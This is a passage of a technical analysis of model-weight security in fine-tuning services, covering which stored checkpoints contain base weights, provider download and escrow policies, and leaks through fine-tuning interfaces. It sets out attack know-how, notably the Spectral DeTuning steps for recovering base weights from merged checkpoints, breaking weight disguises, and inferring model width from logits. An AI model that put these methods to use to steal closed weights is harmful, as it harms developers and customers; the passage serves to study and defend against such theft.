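The value of an early checkpoint depends on the thief. The pre-alignment versions of Nova have had no safety training, and AWS recommends them to approved customers who want to adjust the model's content moderation. A thief would have no refusals to remove, but that saves little effort, since refusals can be easy to train away. The finished model is also much better at following instructions.

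Early checkpoints are more useful than later ones to someone who wants to build a different model. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes the pre-trained model as "at its peak for learning new domains". Once a developer has lowered the learning rate and the weights have settled, teaching the model a large new subject means raising the rate again, which risks damaging what it already knows. AWS is selling the service and gives no measurements on that page. Its technical guide recommends the checkpoint from the end of the constant-rate stage for customers with at least 100 billion tokens of raw text, and a later one for customers with a few thousand question-and-answer pairs. To benefit from the early checkpoint, a thief would therefore need a very large collection of text and the computing power to use it, which points towards a rival developer or a state. For Nova 2.0, the earliest checkpoint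 listed comes after Amazon has already lowered the rate, so AWS does not offer the most adaptable version of that model.

A rival with successive checkpoints could also subtract the weights of one from the next to see which parts of the model a training stage changed and by how much. This would not reveal the training data or the full recipe, but the comparison is impossible with only the finished weights.

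Nova Forge also gives customers early access to new models, which at its launch in December 2025 included Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni. On other services, customers generally train models at least a step behind the newest ones. Before a model's general release, a customer's training job on Nova Forge could be one of the few places outside Amazon's own teams where the weights were in use.

Customers can also mix Amazon's own training data with theirs in these jobs to keep the model from losing its general skills. The sample settings draw half of the mixture from each source. The activations and gradients of such a job then carry traces of both Amazon's and the customer's text.

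An AWS customer selects a checkpoint by writing a name such as "nova-lite-2/pretraining-text-RD" in a settings file. The service then loads the corresponding weights onto machines with restricted access, without giving the customer the files, and keeps the trained results in AWS-managed escrow buckets. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, the Nova team must also approve each subscription, and the role that runs the job needs a special tag to reach the checkpoints. Approval limits the number of customers, but each approved customer can start jobs that load models Amazon would otherwise have no reason to run outside its own research.

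## Stored checkpoints and which of them contain the base model

A training job's data is cleared from memory when its machines start other work, but the files it saved can stay in storage for years. Some of these files contain the developer's whole model, while others contain none of it. A provider can often store a customer's fine-tuning in either form, so its choice of format determines how many copies of the base weights it has to protect.

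### What each file contains

For the 70-billion-parameter model and its rank-16 adapter, a job can leave these files behind:

| File | Size | Base weights inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 168 MB | None |
| Adapter with its optimizer state | 1.2 GB | None |
| Merged checkpoint | 140 GB | All, with a low-rank change added |
| Full fine-tune | 140 GB | All, with small changes that can affect any weight |
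| Full fine-tune with its optimizer state | 980 GB | The same, in a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy |
| Adam's averages m and v alone, from a full job | 560 GB | None |

An adapter file holds no base weights because LoRA never changes them. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes training a pretrained model to run some of its layers repeatedly, once by changing about 181 million weights and once with a rank-16 adapter of 6 million parameters. After the adapter run, the base weights had the same hash (a fingerprint that changes if any number does) as before, so removing the adapter gives back the original model exactly.

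Real adapters can change more than the four matrices per layer in the running example. In *Memorization* (2025), a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 70B changed 560 matrices, seven in each of 80 layers. Such a file is larger than 168 MB but still tiny compared with the base model.

An intermediate checkpoint is the same kind of file as the job's final output. In a full fine-tuning job, the earliest checkpoints are closest to the developer's base model. With AWS's sample settings for Nova 2.0, a typical weight has moved by at most 0.0001 when the job saves its first checkpoint. That is less than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.02, so a 16-bit copy of that checkpoint would hardly differ from the base model.

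The name of the training method does not always indicate what the file contains. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) describes GDLoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains an adapter but also adjusts the base matrices in directions the adapter cannot reach. It needs no extra running averages for the base, so it saves memory much as LoRA does. But the adapter no longer works with the original base, so the provider has to store the altered matrices as well. A provider that treated the output as a small customer file because it came from "a LoRA job" would give those matrices too little protection.

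### A thousand customers

Suppose that 1,000 customers each run one job on the 70-billion-parameter model, and the provider keeps three checkpoints per job. If the checkpoints are adapters, the 3,000 files take up 504 GB, less than four copies of the base model, and none of them contains it. Merged checkpoints would take up 420 TB, and each would be a complete model, worth stealing for the base developer's work even without the customer's fine-tuning. Full fine-tunes would also take up 420 TB, or 2,940 TB if the provider keeps the optimizer state too.

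Copying all 420 TB over a one-gigabit connection would take about 39 days, but a thief who wants the developer's model needs only one file, which would take 19 minutes to copy. Stealing the whole adapter collection would take 67 minutes and harm all 1,000 customers.

Merging an adapter into the base model saves providers the extra arithmetic that a separate adapter requires for every token, but keeping adapters separate lets a provider serve many customers from one loaded base. According to AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), customers can use either full or parameter-efficient training (the family of methods that includes LoRA), but on-demand inference is available only for the parameter-efficient kind. Customers who change the whole model have to reserve capacity. This would make sense if AWS attaches small adapter files to a shared base on demand, though a pricing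 rule is weak evidence of how AWS stores the adapters.

### Recovering the base from several merged checkpoints

A merged checkpoint is close to the developer's model but not identical to it. Its weights are W' = W + BA, where W is the base model's weights and BA is the update from the customer's adapter. Anyone who also has the adapter can subtract BA and recover W, apart from rounding. This is impossible with only one merged file and no adapter, because the sum alone doesn't determine which part came from the customer's training.

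Several merged files from the same base do reveal it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, write the i-th merged matrix as the shared base plus a change Mᵢ of rank r or less:

W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

They then look for the W and the low-rank changes that best explain all n files:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W'ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with rank(Mᵢ) ≤ r

Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half is easy if the other is fixed. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, alternates between the two, separately for each matrix in the model:

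1. Take the average of the merged matrices as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract this guess from each W'ᵢ and keep only the r strongest components of the difference, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds. The result is the new estimate of Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its W'ᵢ and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 300 times for the image models and 1,000 times for the language model.

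The method works because the customers' changes are simple. Three merged versions of one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix give the attacker about 201 million numbers, far more than are needed to solve for the 67 million base weights and three adapters of about 262,000 numbers each.

Two fine-tuned versions may not be enough to determine the base matrix, even though they supply more numbers than there are unknowns. Their difference, W'₁ − W'₂, equals the difference between their low-rank changes, M₁ − M₂, and there may be many ways to divide it between two such changes. *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to train models that adapt well, proves a related result. In its simplified linear model, three or more low-rank variants determine the shared matrix exactly, while two can leave infinitely many solutions. The proof assumes symmetric adapters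 that do not overlap, so it does not guarantee that three real checkpoints are enough.

In practice, Horwitz and colleagues used more than three. They measured success by the mean squared difference between the recovered weights and the true ones, averaged over layers as a power of ten:

| Base model | Merged versions used | Adapter rank | Error of one fine-tuned version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
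| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 16 | 10^−4.6 | 10^−15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 32 | 10^−6.9 | 10^−17.8 |
| Mistral-7B after supervised training | 12 | 64 | 10^−8.7 | 10^−16.5 |
| Mistral-7B after preference training | 8 | 64 | 10^−9.9 | 10^−22.1 |

An error of 10^−16.5 means a typical weight is off by about 0.000000006. The recovered models also behaved like the originals, producing nearly the same images and very similar text. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the method worked on adapters the researchers had not trained themselves. The calculation needs no training data, never runs the model, and took under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards.

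The attack assumes that the attacker has the complete weights of every version, that all versions come from the same base, and that each change is low-rank. The attacker does not need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two versions has a rank of at most rᵢ + rⱼ, and the researchers used such differences to work out every adapter's rank correctly in hundreds of combinations. The same test identifies a file from another base, because its difference from the others has full rank. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) aims to reconstruct, from weights alone, which model descends from which. A thief could use such methods to sort a mixed set of unlabelled checkpoints.

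High-rank adapters make recovery much harder. When Horwitz and colleagues raised the rank from 16 to 32 on the image classifier without adding versions, the mean squared error grew by a factor of at least 400,000. This effect gives the running example little protection, because rank 16 in a matrix 8,192 wide is a smaller fraction of the width than rank 64 in Mistral-7B's matrices, which are at most 4,096 wide in the layers the researchers adapted.

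Recovery also depends on the precision at which the merged files are stored. The recovery errors are far smaller than the gaps between bfloat16 numbers, which suggests that the merged matrices had higher precision. Rounding merged files to 16 bits would disturb the low-rank pattern, so the method should work less well. But rounding could also erase much of the fine-tuning. The supervised Mistral training moved a typical weight by about 0.00005, which is too small a change for bfloat16 to record in a weight near 0.02. If the base was already in bfloat16, many weights in the merged file would return to their original values.

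For a fine-tuning provider, this work has a narrower practical effect than the paper's title suggests. Someone who has stolen five merged checkpoints already has five working models, and recovery adds a copy without any customer's specialisation. Recovery also goes back only as far as the model the customers started from, which on most closed services has already had its safety training. Horwitz and colleagues were worried about a different case, in which a developer uses LoRA for the safety training itself and publishes several versions, but they knew of no model family released that way.

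A thief who knows the base weights W can also subtract them from each merged file to recover each customer's own change. Merging an adapter into the base therefore does not hide it from someone who has several merged files. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) shows that larger datasets tended to produce smaller changes, so these changes carry information about the training set.

### Full fine-tunes and disguised weights

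Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tunes as an open problem and called them probably the hardest case. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) explains part of the difficulty. Full reinforcement fine-tuning changed only a small subset of the weights, but the changes were spread over nearly all the matrices and were not low-rank, so a method that looks for low-rank changes would miss them. Such a checkpoint still exposes much of the developer's base model, because most of its weights are identical to the base model's. A thief with several such checkpoints could guess that a weight with the same value in all of them was never changed, unless different jobs tend to change the same weights.

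For full fine-tuning more generally, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models the change in weights as a low-rank part that does the customer's task plus a remainder that looks like random noise. If that holds widely, a low-rank method could remove the task part and leave the base weights plus the noise. The paper's method is meant to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, and it starts from a known base model, so it is not an attack on a secret base model.

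Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against Spectral DeTuning, but suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of versions. Some methods for stopping people from combining published models by averaging their weights might also work as a defence. The owner multiplies a layer's weights by a secret matrix P and cancels its effect elsewhere in the model, so the outputs stay the same. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) compares its own method with two of this kind, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock. If a provider used a different P for each customer, two merged checkpoints would no longer differ by a low-rank matrix, and step 2 of Spectral DeTuning would fail.

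*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) shows how to break this kind of disguise when the base weights W are public. The disguised matrix is WP + MP, and the customer's part, MP, is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than WP. The attacker can therefore ignore MP at first, search for a matrix T that turns the disguised weights back into W, and apply T to recover the fine-tuned model. Someone trying to steal a closed model has no copy of W to use in this attack, but might instead try to align several disguised checkpoints with one another, since the same base dominates all of them.

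Even a perfect disguise would not protect a single stolen file, because the disguised model still runs. Disguising the weights also makes it harder to store them as an adapter, since their difference from the original base is no longer low-rank and compressing it into an adapter introduces errors. A provider can keep the base out of its checkpoint storage more simply and reliably by leaving the adapter unmerged.

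### Keys, copies and deletion at AWS

Encryption protects a stored checkpoint from someone who can read the storage but has no access to the key. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon Bedrock stores custom models in a bucket (a storage area) that AWS controls. By default, Bedrock encrypts them with keys that AWS owns and that customers cannot see, manage or audit. Customers can instead supply their own key from AWS's key management service. Bedrock uses this key to protect the data keys that encrypt the model's files.

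AWS calls its permission to use the customer's key a grant. The primary grant lasts as long as the custom model is in use. For a single operation, such as training or copying the model, Bedrock creates a narrower secondary grant and retires it when the operation ends. The customer can revoke access at any time, and Bedrock can then no longer read the encrypted model. Customers can also check their logs for Bedrock's requests for the key.

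These controls protect against a stolen disk or a misdirected copy. They do less against an intruder inside Bedrock, because the service must decrypt the model to run it. Revoking the key also does not protect a copy that someone has already decrypted and taken. Controlling the key does not give the customer the file, so the customer does not get the base weights in a full fine-tune.

Customers can copy a custom model, for example to use it in another AWS region. The copy gets its own primary grant and can have its own key, so the customer has to track two models. The role that makes the copy needs permission to decrypt the original. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to give the role that runs a training job only the permissions it needs. The same caution makes sense for copying, because anyone with permission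 to copy a model can create another full model in storage.

When a customer deletes a Bedrock custom model, AWS automatically retires the model's primary grant. Deletion matters for the customer's data as well as the weights. Bedrock does not keep the training file after the job, but AWS warns that the tuned model can repeat parts of it. A customer who trained on confidential text by mistake has to delete the model, clean the data and train again.

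AWS gave customers less control over Nova models trained in SageMaker, its general machine-learning service. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* said that SageMaker stored checkpoints in its own bucket and encrypted them with keys it managed, and that customers could not use their own. The January 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs* said that customers had to contact AWS support to delete old files. AWS had called this clean-up optional in October 2025, so a completed job's checkpoints may stay in storage long after anyone needs them if customers do nothing.

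Old checkpoints can also remain in storage after interest in the product fades. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), AWS set end-of-life dates in September 2026 for three Nova models, and Business Insider reported that Amazon was scaling back development of several. Once a provider retires a base model, customers have little reason to look after the checkpoints they trained from it. The provider could solve this by warning customers and deleting unused checkpoints after a fixed period.

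### How much another copy adds

As with identical inference servers, the number of files is a poor measure of risk. To use invented numbers, suppose each access policy protecting the 3,000 merged checkpoints in the example above has a 0.1% chance per year of failing and letting a thief in. If one policy covers all the files, the annual chance of losing the base weights is 0.1%, the same as for a single file. If ten administrators each guard 300 files under their own rules, and their failures are independent, the chance rises to about 1%. With 3,000 independent policies, it would be 95%.

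The developer's risk therefore depends mainly on the number of separate ways to fail. Each extra file under the same policy adds a little risk, because an engineer could set its permissions wrongly or leave a temporary copy behind, but much less than an extra administrator does.

Customers' interests differ from the provider's. With a single policy for all 1,000 customers, one failure exposes everyone's work, while separate policies would usually limit a failure to one customer. Each customer faces the same 0.1% chance either way. Storing adapters removes the conflict, because the provider can then separate customers without creating new places from which the base model could be stolen.

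Giving each customer a separate key does not create a separate way to steal the base model as long as all the files stay in a bucket that the provider controls, because a thief would need both the file and the means to decrypt it. A customer who lets too many people use the key removes one of those barriers, but the thief would still have to get the file from the provider's bucket.

Copies that the provider's own policy no longer covers deserve the most attention. Examples include a merged checkpoint that an engineer has moved to a debugging machine, a backup run by another team, and a model delivered to another company's cloud. Each has its own administrators, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copies.

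## Whether customers may download what they trained

Providers of closed models usually don't let customers download the models they fine-tune, because a provider can no longer protect a copy that leaves its storage. Their descriptions can suggest otherwise. Microsoft calls the results of fine-tuning "your models that stay in your tenant", meaning the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud. Calling a fine-tuned model the customer's can mean that the customer owns it, that only the customer may use it, or that the customer has the file.

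### Ownership, exclusive use and possession

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets customers keep their input and own the output, which it defines as output "based on the Input". A model trained on a customer's file might fit that definition. But the agreement gives customers no ownership of the services, and it forbids both model extraction and taking data out in ways the services don't permit. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, do not settle who owns tuned weights.

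Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) are clearer. If a customer fine-tunes one of the company's own models, the company keeps the base model and claims no ownership of the customer's "incremental changes". For an adapter, where W' = W + BA, this means the company owns W and the customer has the better claim to BA. The customer still has no right to download BA unless the company agrees in writing, because the terms allow downloads of certain open models and customers' modifications of them, but not of the company's own models.

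A promise of exclusive use means that nobody else may run the model. OpenAI (2026) tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use". Microsoft promises the same for the OpenAI models it hosts, and lets customers delete their tuned versions at any time. The provider still has to read the weights to run the model, so the promise depends on how well the provider isolates customers from one another.

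A customer who has the file for a complete model can keep running it after the provider closes the account or goes out of business. The customer may not fully own the model, however. For example, a customer who downloads a tuned version of Llama is still bound by Meta's licence.

### Current rules

Companies that host open-weight models commonly let customers download the models they trained. Together AI's *Download model* describes a request that returns a compressed model or checkpoint, and an older Together AI help page explains how to choose a checkpoint. Nscale customers can download an archive of the model's settings and weights, according to its *Download model*. Thinking Machines Lab promises to make reasonable efforts to keep downloadable weights available for 30 days after an account closes, unless it closed the account because the customer broke the rules.

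Google treats open-weight and closed models differently. In *From research to production*, a walkthrough of open-weight tuning on Google's developer forum, the tuning job writes its final checkpoint to the customer's own storage. For closed Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes a setting called "Export last checkpoint only", but this just turns off the intermediate checkpoints and isn't evidence that customers can download anything.

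Microsoft has the plainest ban. Its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of Foundry, prohibits customers from downloading any model they have fine-tuned for serverless use, in which Microsoft runs the machines and charges per token.

AWS keeps checkpoints of its closed Nova models in what its *Iterative Training* calls escrow buckets. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* describes a stricter arrangement that the company uses for one newer training method.

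| Service | What the customer owns or controls | The trained file |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Owns inputs and outputs; has exclusive use of the tuned model | The customer gets a model name and no file |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI models | Exclusive use; can delete the model | Microsoft's data terms do not mention downloads |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic), serverless models | Exclusive use; can delete the model and add its own encryption key | The customer cannot download it |
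| Amazon Bedrock | Can supply and revoke the encryption key | Stays in a bucket that AWS controls |
| AWS, Nova trained in SageMaker | Can use the checkpoint in other AWS services | Stays in an escrow bucket |
| AWS, Nova after multi-turn reinforcement learning | Decides who in its account may use the model | The customer cannot download, export or view it |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Chooses the region where the model runs | Runs on Google's platform; download rule unclear |
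| Google Cloud, open-weight models | Chooses where the job writes its results | Goes to the customer's own bucket |
| Thinking Machines Lab, open models | Keeps its training data; the base model's licence applies | The customer may download it |
| Thinking Machines Lab, its own models | The company does not claim the customer's changes | No download unless the company agrees in writing |
| Together AI | Chooses which checkpoint to take | The customer can download it |
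| Nscale | Receives settings as well as weights | The customer can download it |

Whether customers may download what they trained usually depends on whether the base model is secret. Microsoft, however, bans these downloads even when customers can download the base model from the same catalogue. In those cases the ban protects none of the developer's secrets, so it may reflect how Microsoft built or sells the service.

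A download function also lets a thief who gets into a customer's account copy the customer's tuned weights. Together AI's download request needs only an access key, so anyone who steals the key could download them and keep them even after the key is cancelled.

### Amazon's escrow buckets

When a Nova training job ends, SageMaker puts a small archive, `output.tar.gz`, in the customer's storage. It contains a text file, `manifest.json`, with the address of the trained checkpoint. The address starts with "customer-escrow" and the customer's account number, followed by an identifier, the job's name and the training step. The weights are in a bucket in an AWS-managed account. AWS says it does not copy checkpoints to customers' accounts because Nova's weights are proprietary.

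In ordinary escrow, a neutral third party holds something and releases it when certain conditions are met. Here AWS holds the file, but it is an interested party and describes no condition under which the customer would receive the weights.

Customers can use the address in three ways:

- **Further training.** They put the address in the next job's settings in place of a base model's name. Each round must use the same base model and the same method, so a job that began with LoRA cannot switch to full fine-tuning.
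- **Evaluation.** A test job loads the checkpoint and reports how well it performs.
- **Inference.** SageMaker can serve the checkpoint, or the customer can ask Bedrock to import it. In an import, Bedrock checks the files and takes them straight from the Amazon-managed bucket, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*.

AWS lists "download your model artifacts" among the steps for setting up a SageMaker endpoint, but this download goes to the machine that will serve the model. In all three cases, the weights move between AWS services without passing through the customer's storage.

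It is less clear whether a customer could read the files directly. AWS writes that the buckets are "accessible only to your AWS account via IAM permissions" (IAM is its system for controlling access). This could mean the customer can open the files, or only that the customer can authorise AWS services to use them. The second reading fits the setup instructions in AWS's *Getting Started*, where the customer creates a role that lets SageMaker access buckets on the customer's behalf.

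AWS could enforce the second interpretation. Reading a file in another account's bucket requires permission from both accounts, so AWS can refuse direct reads whatever permissions customers give themselves. The iterative training guide does not describe the bucket's access policy, but customers can probably only pass the address on, because the escrow arrangement would not protect Nova's weights if they could copy a full fine-tune out of the bucket.

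AWS clearly rules out downloading, exporting or viewing the model's data in Restricted Model Packages. These packages hold the results of multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from tasks that take several steps. The customer receives an identifier instead of a storage address, and only AWS's own platform can create a package. At first, customers could use packages only for evaluation, but AWS planned to allow further training from the third quarter of 2026.

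An identifier is safer than an address because customers never handle the storage bucket directly, so a mistake in its permissions is less likely to expose the files to them. But AWS writes that in further training, "your training code" will receive the model's files as if it had loaded them from storage. The protection then depends on who wrote that code. For the Nova models that customers import into Bedrock, AWS requires its own training recipes, so customers supply only data and settings.

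Customers have some control over escrowed checkpoints in other ways. They pay for the storage, and the iterative training guide advises them to set rules for archiving or deleting old checkpoints. The guide also mentions customers' encryption keys, and a customer who uses one has to keep it for all later rounds. On both points, the guide describes more customer control than AWS's pages of November 2025 and January 2026 did.

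The guide also gives a better clue than AWS's pricing to how AWS stores LoRA results. Each LoRA round produces a new adapter while the base model stays frozen, and AWS merges the adapters from different rounds with one another. If AWS saves these adapters as separate files, the escrow rule covers files that contain no base weights. The secrecy of Nova's weights explains the rule well for full fine-tunes but less well for adapters.

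### What an exported adapter would disclose

If the developer of a closed model let customers download only their adapters, the adapters could not run on their own. Spectral DeTuning would not work on a collection of adapters either, because it needs merged checkpoints.

The file would still reveal much of the model's design. Adapter files normally label each pair of matrices with its layer, so counting the labels gives the number of layers. The number of columns in A and rows in B give the dimensions of the hidden base matrix. Llama 3.1 70B, whose design is public, shows how far this goes. In each of its 80 layers, a rank-16 adapter can cover four matrices for attention, which combines information from different tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately:

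| Matrices in each layer | Shape of A | Shape of B | Size of each base matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attention matrices | 16 × 8,192 | 8,192 × 16 | 67.1 million |
| Two narrower attention matrices | 16 × 8,192 | 1,024 × 16 | 8.4 million |
| Two feed-forward matrices that widen the data | 16 × 8,192 | 28,672 × 16 | 234.9 million |
| One feed-forward matrix that narrows it again | 16 × 28,672 | 8,192 × 16 | 234.9 million |

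The seven base matrices contain 855.6 million parameters per layer, or 68.5 billion in all. Someone who saw only the adapter could therefore work out the dimensions of the matrices that hold about 97% of the model's 70.6 billion parameters. Most of the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. A rival could learn from the adapter how large the model is and how its developer divided up the parameters, but not the value of any of them. An adapter that covered fewer matrices would reveal less.

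The adapter's values are harder to assess, and what follows is reasoning from the LoRA formulas, not experimental evidence. Take one token, and call the numbers entering a layer x and the gradient at the layer's output g. The gradients for the two adapter matrices are

∇B = g(Ax)ᵀ

∇A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Both x and g depend on the base weights, so training leaves traces of the closed model's internal calculations in the adapter. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, which makes ∇A zero, so only B changes in the first step. With plain gradient descent, every column of B would then be a multiple of g. With Adam, the adapter contains less information about g after the first step, because m/√v has the same size for every parameter and the update depends only on the sign of each gradient. Later steps mix in other tokens and examples.

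A customer could try to undo this mixing by running many tiny jobs on chosen text. In the first layer, x comes almost directly from a token's embedding, so such jobs might recover part of the embedding table. Deeper layers should be much harder to recover, because solving for W would take many matched pairs of a layer's inputs and outputs, and the adapter holds only blended inputs and output gradients.

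The, size of an adapter file also limits how much it can reveal about the base model. An adapter has 1/834 as many numbers as the base model, at the same precision, so a thief would need at least 835 adapters to obtain as much information as the base weights contain, even if every bit were useful. A real attack would probably need far more. The provider could make such an attack harder by requiring a minimum number of training examples per job or watching for customers who run hundreds of tiny jobs.

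Some adapter formats contain information about the base weights. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, also trains scaling factors, which start out as the lengths of the base matrix's columns. PiSSA, another variant, starts A and B from the strongest components of W, so an adapter exported in that form could contain a close approximation of part of the base. If a customer adds new words to the vocabulary, some training programs save the whole embedding table with the adapter. A provider that exports adapters would have to check each file's contents, because even a small file can contain base weights.

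The provider could also encrypt the adapter before handing it over. The customer could keep the file as a backup and return it later, or pass it to another company that runs the same base model and has the key. The adapter is useless without the base model, so the customer would lose little except the ability to study it. Encryption would hide both the adapter's shapes and its values. It would also make the file safer to store, since a thief who had obtained the base model elsewhere could not use the file to run the customer's version.

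### Lock-in, audit and retired models

Customers who cannot download their fine-tuned model have to update it on the provider's schedule. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, where the changes must be redone for each new version of the original. Customers who have the complete model still face that work, but they can put it off indefinitely.

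In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base model. Another participant expected six months' notice, but OpenAI gave three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. On the page with these dates, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and three for specialised variants. OpenAI does not explain there why it gave the shorter notice.

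Microsoft will keep some of the same models running longer than OpenAI will. According to davevoutila, customers can use tuned versions of GPT-4o on Foundry until 31 March 2027, 76 days after OpenAI shuts it down. But a customer who trained GPT-4o at OpenAI has no file to bring to Microsoft. Nor could they easily retrain it there, because Microsoft's deadline for newcomers to start tuning that model was 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced the wind-down. Microsoft's February schedule had no such cut-off for GPT-4.1, but moving would still have meant paying for another training job and testing the result.

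Customers who cannot download their model's weights also have a harder time auditing it. They cannot compute a hash of the weights to check that the provider is still serving the version they tested. Once the provider retires the base model, they cannot rerun an old case to find out why the model gave a disputed answer. OpenAI offers customers an independent auditor's report on its security controls once a year, on written request. The report can show that the controls work in general, but it doesn't let customers inspect their own models.

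### The provider's reply

Providers have a strong reason to refuse downloads of full fine-tunes and merged checkpoints, because the customer's file is also a version of the developer's model. If 1,000 customers each downloaded one, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% a year. A contract could forbid customers to share the file, but it would not bind someone who stole it.

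Providers can also meet some of their customers' needs without letting them download what they trained. They already offer exclusive use and deletion, and some accept customers' own encryption keys. They can also make retirements easier by keeping old models running longer. When Microsoft extended support for tuned GPT-4o models, it acknowledged that not every customer had time to retrain and test a replacement in the few months left. It plans to run tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for a year after training ends. Customers who need the file itself can start from an open-weight model, if one is good enough for the task.

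The security argument is much weaker for adapters, especially encrypted ones. However, an adapter would not help a customer whose base model is no longer available anywhere. Guaranteed hosting for a set period would be more useful to that customer than a download, and the base weights would never have to leave the provider. The provider would have to keep guarding an old model, but it was already doing so.

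## What a fine-tuning interface reveals about closed weights

Customers who cannot download the model they trained still receive progress reports during training and the tuned model's answers afterwards. Much of this data depends on the closed weights, so an outsider could try to work backwards from it to the weights. In 2024, researchers did this for the last layer of OpenAI models through ordinary inference.

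### What the service sends back

A fine-tuning interface can return several kinds of information:

- **Training and validation loss.** In supervised jobs, the loss is usually the average of −log p over the tokens in the customer's answers, where p is the probability the model gave each token.
- **Token log-probabilities.** Tinker returns one for each target token during training, and some inference interfaces return them for the likeliest few tokens.
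- **Job metrics.** After each step of a reinforcement job, OpenAI reports average rewards, token counts and the seconds spent on sampling, training and evaluation.
- **Checkpoints to query.** OpenAI keeps the three reinforcement checkpoints with the best validation rewards. If a customer pauses a job, OpenAI saves another, which the customer can use after a safety screening.
- **Errors and test results.** OpenAI reports how often grading failed and which safety categories the finished model did not pass.

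A loss value reveals much less than the log-probabilities behind it. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the mean loss is 1.386, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 0.25.

Job metrics reveal even less about the weights. OpenAI's sample from a real reinforcement job contains about 50 numbers per step, many of them zeros or duplicates. In the step shown, the model produced about 1.7 million tokens of answers, and the training phase took 402 seconds. A customer could estimate the model's size from these figures only by knowing how many accelerators did the work, because a large model on many accelerators could produce the same figures as a small one on a few.

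Checkpoints are by far the richest source, because customers can send a tuned model as many prompts as they are willing to pay for.

### Weights, architecture, training data and behaviour

An interface leaks weights if outsiders can use it to calculate the values of the model's parameters. It leaks architecture if they can use it to work out the number of layers, the width, or where the provider attaches adapters. The exported adapters discussed earlier would leak architecture.

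Architecture is one kind of "algorithmic insight", the term that the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. The report treats these insights as a separate asset from weights because they are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a 140 GB file for years would not stop someone from learning a useful fact about the model's design.

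Fine-tuning can also reveal what a developer trained on. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test for people who suspect that a developer used their dataset without permission. They fine-tune the model on that dataset and on material the developer could not have used, then compare how each changes the model's answers. Withholding log-probabilities does not prevent the test, because it needs only the text of the answers. The test reveals nothing about the value of any weight.

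Copying a model's behaviour requires even less access. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual process, which is to send the model many prompts, record its answers, and train another model on them. The copy may differ in size and design, and its weights need not resemble the original's. Anyone with ordinary inference access can do this, so a fine-tuning service adds little to the developer's risk of being copied. A customer's tuned model is a new target, but only someone who can send it prompts can copy it this way.

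### Why output scores reveal the model's width

The last step of a language model is unusually easy to analyse. After the final layer, the model has a list of numbers for the current position in the text, called the hidden vector h. In the running example it has 8,192 entries, the model's width. The model multiplies h by an output matrix U to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

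z = U · h

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, z contains 128,000 numbers, but the 8,192 numbers in h determine all of them. The scores can therefore vary in at most 8,192 independent ways.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows how an outsider could notice this. Let the rows of U be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and send the model three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector h | Logits z |
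|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The outsider sees only the right-hand column. The third list is twice the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two. Only two of the lists are independent, so the width is 2. In the running example, the outsider would find 8,192 independent lists and then no more.

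Services that expose scores usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this barely changes the argument. For each prompt, the log-probabilities equal the logits minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the average from each prompt's list of log-probabilities removes the constant, and the resulting lists still span at most 8,192 dimensions.

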